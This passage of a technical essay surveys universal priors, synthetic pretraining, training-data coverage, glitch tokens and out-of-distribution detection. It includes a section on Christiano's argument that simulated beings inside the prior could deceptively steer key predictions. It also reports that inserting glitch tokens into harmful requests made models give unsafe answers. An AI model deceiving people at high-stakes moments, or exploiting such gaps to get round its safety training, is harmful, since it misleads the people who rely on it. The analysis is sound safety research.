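In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) makes data by passing random characters through neural networks with random parameters, then passing the output through further networks. Purely random text contains nothing to learn, but each pass adds structure, such as characters that recur in predictable places. With a suitable family of networks, the resulting distribution approaches a universal one as the number of passes and the permitted length grow. Bloem trained Transformers on this data and tested them on six simple datasets they had never seen. All did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In some cases they beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five before it, though the simple model did better on some other synthetic sources.

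A well-known objection is that no learning method can beat any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Bloem answers that the data people want to predict come from some combination of computation and randomness, and that this broad assumption is enough for some patterns to be useful everywhere.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models closer to practical size, with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, on synthetic data from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and drew a new random rule for every sequence, so the model had to infer the rule from the grids it had already seen. After 164 million tokens of this data, they trained the models on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

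The 3-billion-parameter model reached a 6% lower perplexity on educational web pages than one trained from scratch. A perplexity of N means that predicting the next token is as hard, on average, as guessing among N equally likely options, and a 6% drop corresponds to about 0.09 bits per token. The model trained from scratch needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity. Training first on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text helped less than training first on the automata. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the success rate of a 1.6-billion-parameter model rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

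These gains are real but have little to do with universality. In the second phase the models trained only on text, up to 98 billion tokens of it, so the best predictor for that phase depends only on the text. The automata gave the network a better starting point but did not add environments to the distribution used to compute its final loss.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, came closer to Solomonoff's idea. They train two randomly initialised Transformers: a generator that writes programs for a universal machine, and a learner that predicts the bytes those programs print. They reward the generator for programs on which training would move the learner's parameters along the same line as its recent progress. They had first considered rewarding programs that the learner found hard, but a program can be made arbitrarily hard to predict by having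 it print random bytes. Under the reward they use, programs that the learner has mastered and programs that print pure noise both receive almost no reward.

The learner never trains on natural data, yet its loss on text, images, speech, music and DNA fell steadily with more computation, although its loss on text and DNA was used to choose settings such as the learning rate. Models trained for comparison on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly. A search of 164 million programs sampled from that prior found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator had found all of these within 512 rounds, while sampling from the fixed prior would have taken more than 53,000 on average.

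That comparison counts against the fixed prior as a practical training distribution. Both methods can in principle reach every program, but only the one that shifted weight towards learnable programs scaled well. However, the generator's distribution changes from round to round, so there is no single mixture for the learner to match, and Solomonoff's bound doesn't apply. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues have not yet shown that the effect holds at larger sizes.

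Genewein and colleagues go further and propose, from the research as a whole, that a large and varied collection of human writing, code and mathematics is an approximately universal distribution, though a heavily biased one. As evidence they cite Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text. Used as a compression program, it shrank image data to 48.0% of its original size, against 61.7% for the image format PNG, and audio to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the model's own size. Something learned from text clearly helps with pictures and sound. But a low loss doesn't show how a model weights programs, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* notes that any sufficiently general predictor would exploit statistical regularities. Genewein and colleagues accept that human data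 don't cover the outputs of all programs, and that Transformers with a fixed context are not universal computers.

### No computable predictor is universal

Suwandi's proof used a computable sequence that defeats a given predictor, of a kind the philosopher Hilary Putnam had described in 1963. In Sterkenburg's short version, each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the correct symbol never gets a probability above 50%. Therefore, no computable predictor is universal.

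A trained network is a predictor of this kind. The program that generates its worst sequence might have to contain a copy of the network, which would make the program billions of bits long. Such a sequence is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, but anyone with the network's parameters could easily produce it.

Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can calculate it. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding each one's weight when it prints x. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg proves that this ratio can't be approximated from below. The estimates converge, but we can never tell how close they are.

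Any real training distribution therefore leaves something out. With the limits that Grau-Moya and colleagues chose, a program that outputs all 256 symbols has fewer than four steps per symbol. An output that only slower programs can produce has probability zero. Raising the step limit allows more programs, but every finite limit excludes infinitely many environments, including some with very short programs that take a long time to run.

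### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two universal machines after a run of zeros. On a "natural" machine, the shortest program consistent with the data prints zeros forever. On a "gruesome" one, a built-in instruction prints some zeros and then switches to ones, and it is shorter than the instruction for printing only zeros. The first machine's prior predicts another zero, while the second's may predict a one. Both machines are universal, and nothing in Solomonoff's theory favours the first.

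The usual answer is that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate, but this doesn't help with short sequences. If one machine can imitate another with a program of 1,000 bits, the first machine's prior gives every sequence at least 2^(−1,000) times the probability that the second's does, so its total log loss is at most about 1,000 bits higher. That difference is negligible over a billion symbols, but on a sequence of 256 zeros and ones the bound guarantees nothing, because a predictor that gave each symbol a probability of 1/2 would lose only 256 bits. Most prompts to a language model are closer to 256 symbols long than to a billion.

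Neth argues that even the long-run answer fails for any predictor people can build. Two exact Solomonoff priors agree on which events have probability zero, so by a classical theorem their predictions almost surely converge. Two computable approximations may not agree on this, because by Putnam's argument each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the sequence can differ between them. Their predictions may then never converge, and on some data their disagreement can even grow. So defenders of Solomonoff prediction can't claim both that people may use a computable approximation and that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run.

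Sterkenburg argues that the freedom to choose a machine makes the idea of approximating Solomonoff induction nearly empty. Given any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine, with suitable limits on length and time, for which that predictor counts as an approximation. He advises developers to ask which assumptions their learning method makes and which data those assumptions suit. The same concern applies to the idealised predictor, because its "correct" probabilities are correct relative to a training prior, and calling that prior universal does little to specify it.

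### The weight of things people care about

A universal distribution spreads its probability over an enormous number of programs. An environment whose shortest program is only 100 bytes long has a weight of around 2^(−800), or one in 10^241, so no training set will ever contain a sample of it. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that a random program could in principle draw a cow, play chess or print the works of Shakespeare, but is extremely unlikely to do any of these.

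That weight would be adequate for the ideal predictor, whose squared error would total at most 555 over an endless sequence. But a trained network has some excess loss η, which adds a penalty of up to η/w, and when w is this small the penalty makes the guarantee useless.

Facts about our world make this even harder. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that appear in many kinds of data, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, such as the names and dates in a history book. Their learner can keep getting better at the patterns with more computation, but it can't discover the contingent information from random programs, because a universal machine doesn't make one history more likely than another equally simple one. The learner has to get that information from observation.

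One compromise is to mix the two kinds of data, and Li and Teng's theorem on shifted weights supports this where the synthetic data raise the share of tasks that matter. An ideal predictor would also lose little from mixing. Suppose that 1% of the training sequences come from random programs and 99% from human sources. Each human environment keeps 99% of its weight, which raises its bound by 0.014 bits, and each computable environment keeps 1% of its universal weight, which raises its bound by 6.6 bits. With exact samples from M, the mixture would be formally universal with only these small increases in the bounds. A real network would gain much less, because it would learn the common programs in that 1% but have no examples of the rest.

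### Prompts that the environment did not produce

Solomonoff's bound averages over histories that the true environment μ generates, so it doesn't cover predictions made after a history that μ would never produce. For example, if μ prints zeros forever, the bound doesn't cover what the predictor M does after the prompt "0001". M still makes a definite prediction there, because some programs do print that string, but the prediction depends on which programs with output beginning "0001" are short on the chosen machine.

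People often use language models in this way, for example by asking for a newspaper article dated ten years ahead or pasting together two documents that no author would have combined. The universal prior M gives every finite string some probability, so a correct conditional distribution exists for any such prompt. That distribution reflects the programs most likely to have produced the prompt, and it need not match what would happen if the prompt were true. A faithful model would reproduce the distribution even when it doesn't match.

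*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives a helpful result for inputs that follow no computable rule as a whole but contain some predictable bits. For example, the odd-numbered bits might be arbitrary, while each even-numbered bit copies the one before it. Suppose a computable rule predicts some of the bits, is always right when it does, and can decide on any input whether to predict. The paper proves that a version of Solomonoff's predictor, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, eventually makes the same predictions. The theorem does not cover the arbitrary bits.

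This resembles a long series of questions that a person chooses freely and a fixed rule answers. The predictor can learn to answer the questions without predicting them. But it first has to see many answers from the same rule in one sequence, and a single strange prompt doesn't provide them.

### Christiano's argument

All of these problems are compatible with the ideal being safe if we could compute it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned its safety too in a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* He argued from five premises that agents inside the prior's hypotheses might control some of its predictions.

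1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them. M penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a simple set of physical laws left to run for billions of simulated years can have a high weight.
2. Some of those beings work out that someone elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make important decisions, and they want to influence the outcome.
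3. They can affect what their program prints. Such a program needs a rule for reading its output off the simulated universe, for instance from the states of certain particles. The beings can guess which rules are simple and arrange the matter in those places.
4. They can print the same data that the predictor has already seen, and depart from the truth only when a decision depends on the next prediction.
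5. Their program can be as short as the honest one, or shorter. The honest program has to specify our universe and also where in it the predictor's sensor sits, which might take many bits. The beings can aim at sequences on which important decisions depend, and so avoid part of that cost.

If all five hold, the beings' programs could have a large share of the weight at the moments that matter. If the honest program were 10 bits longer than theirs, theirs would outweigh it by about a thousand to one. Earlier data would not change this ratio, because both programs would have made the same predictions up to that moment.

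The error bound limits the damage the beings can do, but not by enough to be reassuring. As one reply points out, they can't deceive the predictor indefinitely, because a deterministic program drops out of the mixture as soon as it prints a false symbol. Still, if the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error can reach 693, which allows 346 confident and completely wrong predictions, and even one might be enough to do damage if someone acted on it.

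Critics can also attack the second and third premises, because beings in a computable universe can't calculate M. But those beings don't need M's exact value, and rough guesses about which machines and output rules are simple might be enough. The fifth premise seems to me the weakest, and much depends on it.

The argument compares the lengths of two programs that nobody has written, and the result depends on the choice of machine. The beings also have to divide their efforts among all the sequences they might want to influence, which lowers the weight on each.

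A more practical reply relies on time limits. A program that simulates a universe until intelligent life appears will not finish within 1,000 steps or any other feasible limit, so truncated training data contain no such programs. The same limit also excludes the benign program that simulates our universe from its beginning. The remaining programs are shortcuts that predict the data without simulating all of physics, and Christiano's comparison of program lengths doesn't obviously apply to them.

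*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, 2021) proposes a safeguard for a system that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The system keeps a set of its most probable hypotheses, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If a hypothesis suddenly departs from the truth, the system then asks instead of acting. The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be in the set. If deceptive hypotheses outweigh it by a thousand to one, the system has to keep very improbable hypotheses and will ask more often.

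Nobody has shown that Christiano's premises hold for any particular machine, and the replies leave the argument with little bearing on networks trained on truncated programs or human text. The argument still matters for how an idealised predictor is defined. A model that matched M exactly would have no goal of its own and would output the correct conditional probabilities, as porby's ideal requires. The goals would belong to beings inside its hypotheses, much as a saboteur's goals belong to a character in a text, except that no user would have asked for them. The more closely a model learned M, the more accurately it would reproduce these beings' influence.

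## How much of the input space does real training data cover?

Developers train language models mostly on text that people have written, so the training data's coverage depends on what those people happened to write. That text covers almost none of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different inputs of 20 tokens. DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. A corpus of that size contains at most 33 trillion different runs of 20 tokens, or about one in every 3 × 10^86 possible runs. It cannot even contain every run of three tokens, since there are 10^15 of those.

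More data will not close the gap. Language training sets have been growing 3.7-fold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, closing the gap would take another 150 years and more tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Growth should run into limits much sooner, because the largest public collections of text are only about ten times the size of the largest training sets, which would reach that size in less than two years at the current rate.

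Nearly all of those 10^100 inputs are gibberish, though, and few people need good predictions after gibberish. The count is relevant only to literal coverage, which is whether an exact string appeared in training. Pattern coverage is whether the data contain the regularities a good prediction depends on. Coverage in use is how well the data match the inputs people and programs send. A model with almost no literal coverage can still predict well if its data contain the right patterns and it has learned them.

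### Literal coverage of ordinary text

Literal coverage falls quickly as strings get longer, even for ordinary writing. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens, to look up strings of any length. They checked 500 human-written documents, drawn from Reddit and scientific papers, that postdate the Pile's cut-off. The Pile lacked 5% of the two-token runs in these documents and 98% of the ten-token runs. On average, the longest run ending at a given position that also occurs in the Pile was 4.7 tokens long. DeepSeek's corpus is a hundred times larger, which should lengthen such matches, but probably by only a few tokens, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible runs.

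The Pile's test documents overlapped with the training data far more. The average match was 30 tokens long, and 2.4% of the test documents appeared word for word in the training data. The loss on a test set like this partly measures memorisation.

Language models nevertheless produce mostly new text. Merrill and colleagues sampled from Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, and found that 93% of the ten-token runs in its output did not appear in the Pile. McCoy and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, had earlier found that most runs of five or more words from smaller models were new. A model that only looked up stored strings could not do this, though the new text isn't necessarily accurate.

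### Recombining patterns

The best reply to the counting argument is that a model can handle an input it hasn't seen if it has seen the parts and learned how they fit together. There are 10^20 ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add, but the method taught in school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A few thousand worked examples could show all of these parts and so cover all 10^20 questions. If language is like addition, a training distribution could be close to universal as long as it gave some weight to every pattern.

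Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, derived mathematical conditions that are sufficient for this kind of generalisation. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, designed a task to isolate it and test whether a trained network achieves it. Each input is a string of three symbols drawn from a set of 50. A random table maps the first two symbols to an intermediate symbol, and a second random table maps that symbol and the third input symbol to the answer. They trained a small transformer on 10,000 of the 125,000 possible inputs. The training inputs used only a "seen" 70% of the entries in each table.

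Two opening pairs are interchangeable if they lead to the same intermediate symbol. A model can learn this from examples in which both pairs precede the same third symbol and give the same answer. Chang and colleagues define coverage as the set of inputs reachable from the training examples by swapping interchangeable parts. On inputs that needed an unseen table entry, accuracy stayed at chance (one in 50) however long the model trained.

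Within the covered inputs, the network's accuracy depended on the amount of evidence. One shared context is enough in principle to show that two pairs are interchangeable, and by that standard 5,000 training examples already covered every test question built from seen entries. The network learned quickly when the pairs shared many contexts, but when they shared only one or two, its accuracy still lagged after tens of thousands of passes through the data. Chang and colleagues also found that networks did badly when one symbol affected the answer by two routes. Training them to write out intermediate steps reduced the data they needed but did not remove the problem.

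The failure outside the coverage was unavoidable, because nobody can infer one entry of a random table from the others. Real language has regularities that random tables lack, so one in 50 is too pessimistic an estimate for it. The result about evidence probably carries over better to real language. A combination can be in the training distribution and logically inferable, yet have so little support that the model gets it wrong. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) therefore treats coverage of the components as a matter of degree, and extends the analysis from small networks to Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B, two openly available language models.

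In an experiment on chat models, skills carried over unevenly to unfamiliar inputs. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts a given word the same way every time, so training data rarely contains "capital" as seven one-letter tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models exam questions cut into single characters. The text was the same, but the tokens were very different from those in training.

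| Model | School science, normal tokens | School science, single characters | Mixed exam subjects, normal tokens | Mixed exam subjects, single characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 94.4% | 90.8% | 71.7% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.3% | 69.8% | 68.2% | 44.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 85.4% | 36.4% | 59.5% | 30.4% |

Qwen handled the change well, while OLMo's score fell most of the way to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Their scores on normal tokens were much closer together, so those scores alone could not have predicted the difference. But Qwen lost more than OLMo on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, dropping 26.6 points compared with 19.0. Recombination works in large models, but how far it extends depends on the model and the task, so developers have to test for it.

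### Glitch tokens

Recombination can't make up for a part the model never learned. The clearest examples are glitch tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different data. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, even if it is almost absent from the model's data. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may make something up, get stuck repeating itself or fail to copy the string.

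Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens automatically. A network stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In many models, training steadily shrinks the embeddings of tokens that don't appear in the data until they are close to zero. Land and Bartolo used small embeddings and a related sign to rank each model's tokens by how likely they were to be under-trained. They then tested the top 2% with repetitive prompts on which a model gives a normal token a high probability. If a token's probability never reached 1%, they counted it as under-trained.

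Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, whose training data are public, and the ranking closely matched how often each token had appeared. Every model they tested had under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Much of the variation between models comes from a mismatch between the data used to train the tokenizer and the data used to train the model. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer came from the same corpus as its training text, had 10 confirmed cases. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on a new corpus, had 200, including SolidGoldMagikarp. In the programming model StarCoder2, they traced several long tokens to a single document showing how long a Java variable name can be.

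One document could shape the vocabulary, which shows how much influence a little text has where there is no other text. For the same reason, a few planted documents can determine how a model behaves on a rare phrase.

The problem persists in newer models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Tang, Qi and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary of ten open models, several of them from 2026, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. On average, 14.9% of tokens failed. The test is much broader, so this doesn't mean that glitch tokens have become more common since 2024. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only at counting characters, which language models often get wrong for common words too.

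Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of these glitch tokens without changing the models, by replacing them with sequences of other tokens that spell the same string. For example, a model described a fort-building game when the prompt contained "fortawesome" as a single token, but correctly described a library of icons when the prompt contained "fort awesome" instead. The model had learned the fact and could retrieve it from familiar tokens, but not from one it had barely seen in training.

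Such gaps can also weaken a model's safety training. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them before the repair and 6.1% after it.

### Rare concepts

Glitch tokens are the extreme end of a gradual effect. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured it in models that handle both images and text. "Zero-shot" means doing a task without having trained on examples of it. They took 4,029 concepts, such as species, objects and activities, from standard tests and counted how many image-caption pairs in five training sets contained each concept in both the image and the caption. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP, which matches images to captions, and 24 models that generate images from text.

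Performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of examples of a concept. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds a certain number of points, the next gain of that size takes another 9,000 examples, and the one after that another 90,000. Most concepts are rare in all five datasets, so most are at the low end of this curve. Models did markedly worse on a new test that Udandarao and colleagues built from rare concepts.

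The trend persisted when the 50 million images most similar to the test images were removed from a training set of 200 million, and also when the images and captions were wholly synthetic, so near-copies of the test images don't explain it. It is still a correlation, and common concepts may be easier in ways that these controls miss. CLIP learns by matching images with captions, so the result does not transfer directly to models that learn by predicting text.

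However, later work on text supports the same conclusion. Merrill and colleagues found that language models complete a sequence with lower loss if it appeared more often in training. Chang and colleagues suggest that their result about evidence explains why models perform poorly on rare material, because a rare combination has few contexts to support it. This is also consistent with Li and Teng's penalty for rare environments. Oversampling would help, but developers first have to know which material is missing.

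### Why the loss is a poor guide

The average loss may not reveal what is missing. Chen and colleagues studied this for tasks in which a model makes several attempts and a checker picks out a good one. They define a coverage profile, which in the notation used above is

Cov_N = the probability that M(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a prompt and y is a complete response drawn from the data. In words, it is the share of responses that the model underrates by a factor of N or more. A low value is good. If a model underrates a response 1,000-fold, that response is unlikely to turn up in 100 attempts.

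The excess loss is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so it can improve even as the number of very bad cases grows. Suppose model A gives every response in the data a quarter of its correct probability and puts the rest on nonsense. Its excess loss is 2 bits, but sampling a few more times makes up for the error. Model B gives one tenth of the responses a thousandth of their correct probability and gives the others slightly too much. Its excess loss is only 0.86 bits, so a developer choosing by loss would pick it, even though it will almost never produce anything from that tenth.

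Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern in a graph-reasoning task, where the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage could get worse. The version with the lowest KL divergence was therefore not the best for repeated attempts, and choosing a version through a tournament designed to favour coverage worked better. Chen and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence still limits Cov_N, which is at most KL / ln(N/e), with KL in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.69). For model B and N = 1,000, the bound is 10.1% and the true figure is 10%.

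Chen and colleagues use the term "coverage principle" for the tendency of next-token training to keep Cov_N small. They explicitly assume that the data contain good responses to the task with a probability that is not too small, and write that otherwise there is little hope of good coverage on the task. The principle therefore describes how well a model inherits its data's coverage, and can't show that the data were broad enough.

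### Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Gaps in coverage would matter less if a system could detect when an input falls in one and stop. Out-of-distribution detection tries to do this by scoring each input on how much it differs from the training data and flagging those that score above a threshold.

The probability that a language model gives to a prompt is an obvious but unreliable score for how familiar the prompt is. Every particular long text is improbable, even a familiar one, and a probable text can still be strange. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable record of 100 tosses is all heads. A detector that flags improbable records would never flag that record, although fewer than three records in 100,000 are all heads.

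The overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs also puts a mathematical limit on any detector. This overlap is the sum, over all inputs, of the smaller of the input's probabilities under the two distributions. The share of familiar inputs that a detector flags plus the share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses is always at least as large as the overlap. If the overlap is 30% and the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs, it misses at least 25% of the unfamiliar ones. Overlap is hard to avoid with text, since an ordinary sentence can appear in a new situation.

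Developers also have samples only from P. Any rule that accepts those samples fits the data, so developers have to assume something about R to choose between such rules. A system can therefore learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they are well separated from familiar ones and its developers have some idea of how they will differ. If either condition fails, detection is not guaranteed.

Another method is to train several networks (an ensemble) on the same data from different random starting values and compare their answers. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but elsewhere their answers depend partly on the starting values. The comparison gives information that a single probability lacks. If two networks both give an outcome a probability of 50%, the outcome may be as random as a coin toss. If one gives it 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but at least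 one of them is wrong and more data would help. A comparison can reveal differences like those among the three models that Reizinger and colleagues trained, which had the same test loss but completed unusual prompts differently.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may share a bias. For example, networks trained with the same tokenizer and corpus have all had very little training on the same glitch tokens. An ensemble of large models also takes a lot of compute, since each member needs its own training run.

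The usual response to a warning sign is to abstain and pass the question to a person. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) explains why low confidence is a poor trigger for this. A classifier is normally least confident near the boundary between its categories. Where there are many training examples, this low confidence makes sense because the boundary runs through the region where the categories overlap. Where there are no examples, only the classifier's inductive bias determines the boundary, so an input there may lie far from the boundary and get a confident answer that no data support.

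Varshney recommends that a person examine every input with a rare combination of features. This could work for a medical classifier with a few dozen measurements per patient. But if "rare" meant literally unseen, a chatbot would abstain almost every time, because 98% of the ten-token runs in new text are unseen. A chatbot needs a test for whether the underlying patterns are familiar, which is much harder to define.

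### Predicting the model's own loss

A more recent approach trains a second model to predict the first one's loss on each input. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when this helps for yes-or-no questions. Every predictor already implies an estimate of its own loss. Under squared error, an answer of 70% implies an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The model described earlier gives this answer to two kinds of question whose correct answers are 60% and 80%, so its real average losses are 0.25 and 0.17. A loss predictor that could tell the two kinds apart would be more accurate than the model's own estimate.

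Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a loss predictor beats the model's own estimate, the model fails multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration that must hold within every group of inputs that a chosen set of tests can pick out. Conversely, such a failure makes a better loss predictor possible. The exception is an answer of 50%, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so the loss doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. In their experiments, loss predictors improved more on the model's own estimate when the model's multicalibration was worse.

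So a loss predictor that works can also be used to correct the model. Improving on an idealised predictor's estimate of its own loss would require information that the predictor lacked, such as a doctor's notes on a patient when the predictor has seen only the X-ray.

Correcting a model for many groups at once need not take much more data than correcting it for one. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms whose predictions serve infinitely many tasks and loss functions. The number of samples needed to reach error ε grows roughly as 1/ε² if the predictor may randomise its answers and 1/ε³ if it may not. Under mild assumptions, learning all the tasks together can take about as many samples as learning one.

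Both results are encouraging where a model does poorly on inputs the data cover, but neither helps with inputs the data lack. Gollakota and colleagues' loss predictor learns from labelled examples, and the theorem measures its performance on the distribution those examples came from. If no example comes from some region of inputs, the loss predictor has to extrapolate there, just as the model whose loss it predicts does.

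### Guarantees that do not need coverage

A predictor that keeps learning while in use could avoid some of these problems. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano compares batch and online guarantees. A batch guarantee means that a predictor will do well on new examples from the distribution it trained on. Christiano considers this almost impossible to apply rigorously in practice, because the inputs a system receives after training normally come from a different distribution. With an online guarantee, the predictor's total score will be close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, for any sequence of inputs.

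The gap between the two totals, called regret, can be small. An equal mixture of a million predictors loses at most 20 bits more than the best one, even on a sequence chosen by an adversary. The mixture learns from each outcome as it arrives, so no training set has to cover the sequence in advance.

But the guarantee limits the total error as measured by log loss, which doesn't account for how much harm each error does. A total of twenty bits is enough for two predictions in which the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand while the best predictor is certain of it. Two such mistakes could be fatal in a system that controls a chemical plant, though they would hardly matter in one that chooses headlines for a news site. Varshney draws a similar distinction between services that make billions of unimportant predictions, for which the average is a reasonable measure,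 and uses such as medical diagnosis or prison sentencing, where a single prediction can change someone's life.

Christiano describes how badly a system could fail if we know only that it predicts at least as well overall as any human. Suppose its inputs contain trivial details that look random to people but that the system can predict. If it gains one bit over people on each of 1,000 such details, it could give the truth a probability of one in a thousand on each of 100 important questions and still match the human total. If people rely on it for fewer than 100 important decisions, it could be wrong about all of them.

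The example shows that the guarantee permits this behaviour, but Christiano calls it very unnatural, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces it. One could exclude it by comparing the system with simple modifications of itself, such as a team in which a person can consult the system but uses their own judgement on important questions. If the team would score much better, the system does not meet the standard. Christiano still finds this approach unsatisfying.

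Online learning also needs feedback, and nobody can check the answers to some of the most valuable questions. Developers might train a predictor on questions paired with people's answers, then ask it something that people can't answer. A model that gives correct answers and a model that predicts what people would say could fit the training examples equally well. Christiano doubts that any natural property of a predictor would ensure it learns to give correct answers. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because "if you can test something, you can train it". Developers could also have used any example that separates the two models in a test to train the predictor.

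## Does a low loss show that a network has learned the right predictions?

A network can get an input wrong even where the training data cover it. Li and Teng's theorems show how much error a low average loss allows, but not how much real networks make. To measure that, researchers take cases where they can calculate the best predictor's output and compare it with the output of trained networks.

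### Where the excess loss comes from

For text in the training set, the predictions that minimise the loss can be found by counting. If a string occurs 1,000 times and "the" follows it 300 times, a model minimises its loss on those data by giving "the" a probability of 30%. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared these counted frequencies with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. Izzo measured the mismatch as the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to agree. Most long strings occur only once, so Izzo sampled evenly across lengths and frequencies. For 20% of the sample, less than 0.6% of the probability was out of place. Many of these strings were templates or computer code with only one likely continuation. For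 some other strings, almost all of the probability was out of place.

In some of those mismatches, the model's prediction is better than the one from the corpus counts. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the corpus, so the counts give the one token that follows it a probability of 100%. The largest model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, which is closer to how people write. A training set is only a sample, and a network that fully minimised its loss on that sample would have memorised features that are there by chance.

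Izzo also found large mismatches on strings that occur more than 10,000 times. Among these, the mismatch rose with the real uncertainty about the next token (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model). For example, a fragment of Java code ending in "private String" occurs 14,151 times, followed by many different variable names, and the model misplaced 79% of its probability. Izzo concludes that it is hard for models to represent genuine uncertainty. A simpler reason may be that training rarely scored the model's prediction from the fragment alone. Pythia trained on chunks of 2,049 tokens, so a string with 14,151 occurrences opens a chunk only about seven times. In all other cases, the model also had the preceding text.

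Limited capacity is another cause of excess loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, however long it trains.

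Modern networks have a subtler restriction, because the last layer computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a vector of a few thousand numbers, which rules out some combinations of distributions. To test whether this explained the mismatches, Izzo fitted vectors of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, directly to about 84,000 of the observed distributions. The fit was far better than any trained model's, so this restriction is probably not the main cause, though the sample was tiny compared with the 300 billion predictions made in training.

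A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, because each token passes through the same layers once. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes how a Transformer could track the hidden state of a random process, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. A network of fixed depth can't use this method on arbitrarily long inputs, though a better method might need fewer layers. Writing out intermediate steps gives a network more computation. When Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Spelling the word out also helped by separating letters that the tokenizer groups into pieces such as "EEP".

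Finally, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and chance affects where it stops. Izzo compared Pythia models of the same size that differed only in their starting values and the order of their data. At 70 million parameters, two runs differed more from each other, on average, than from the counts. At the two larger sizes tested, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts. Increasing scale seems to remove much of the randomness but leave a deviation from the counts that the runs share.

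### Networks with the same loss

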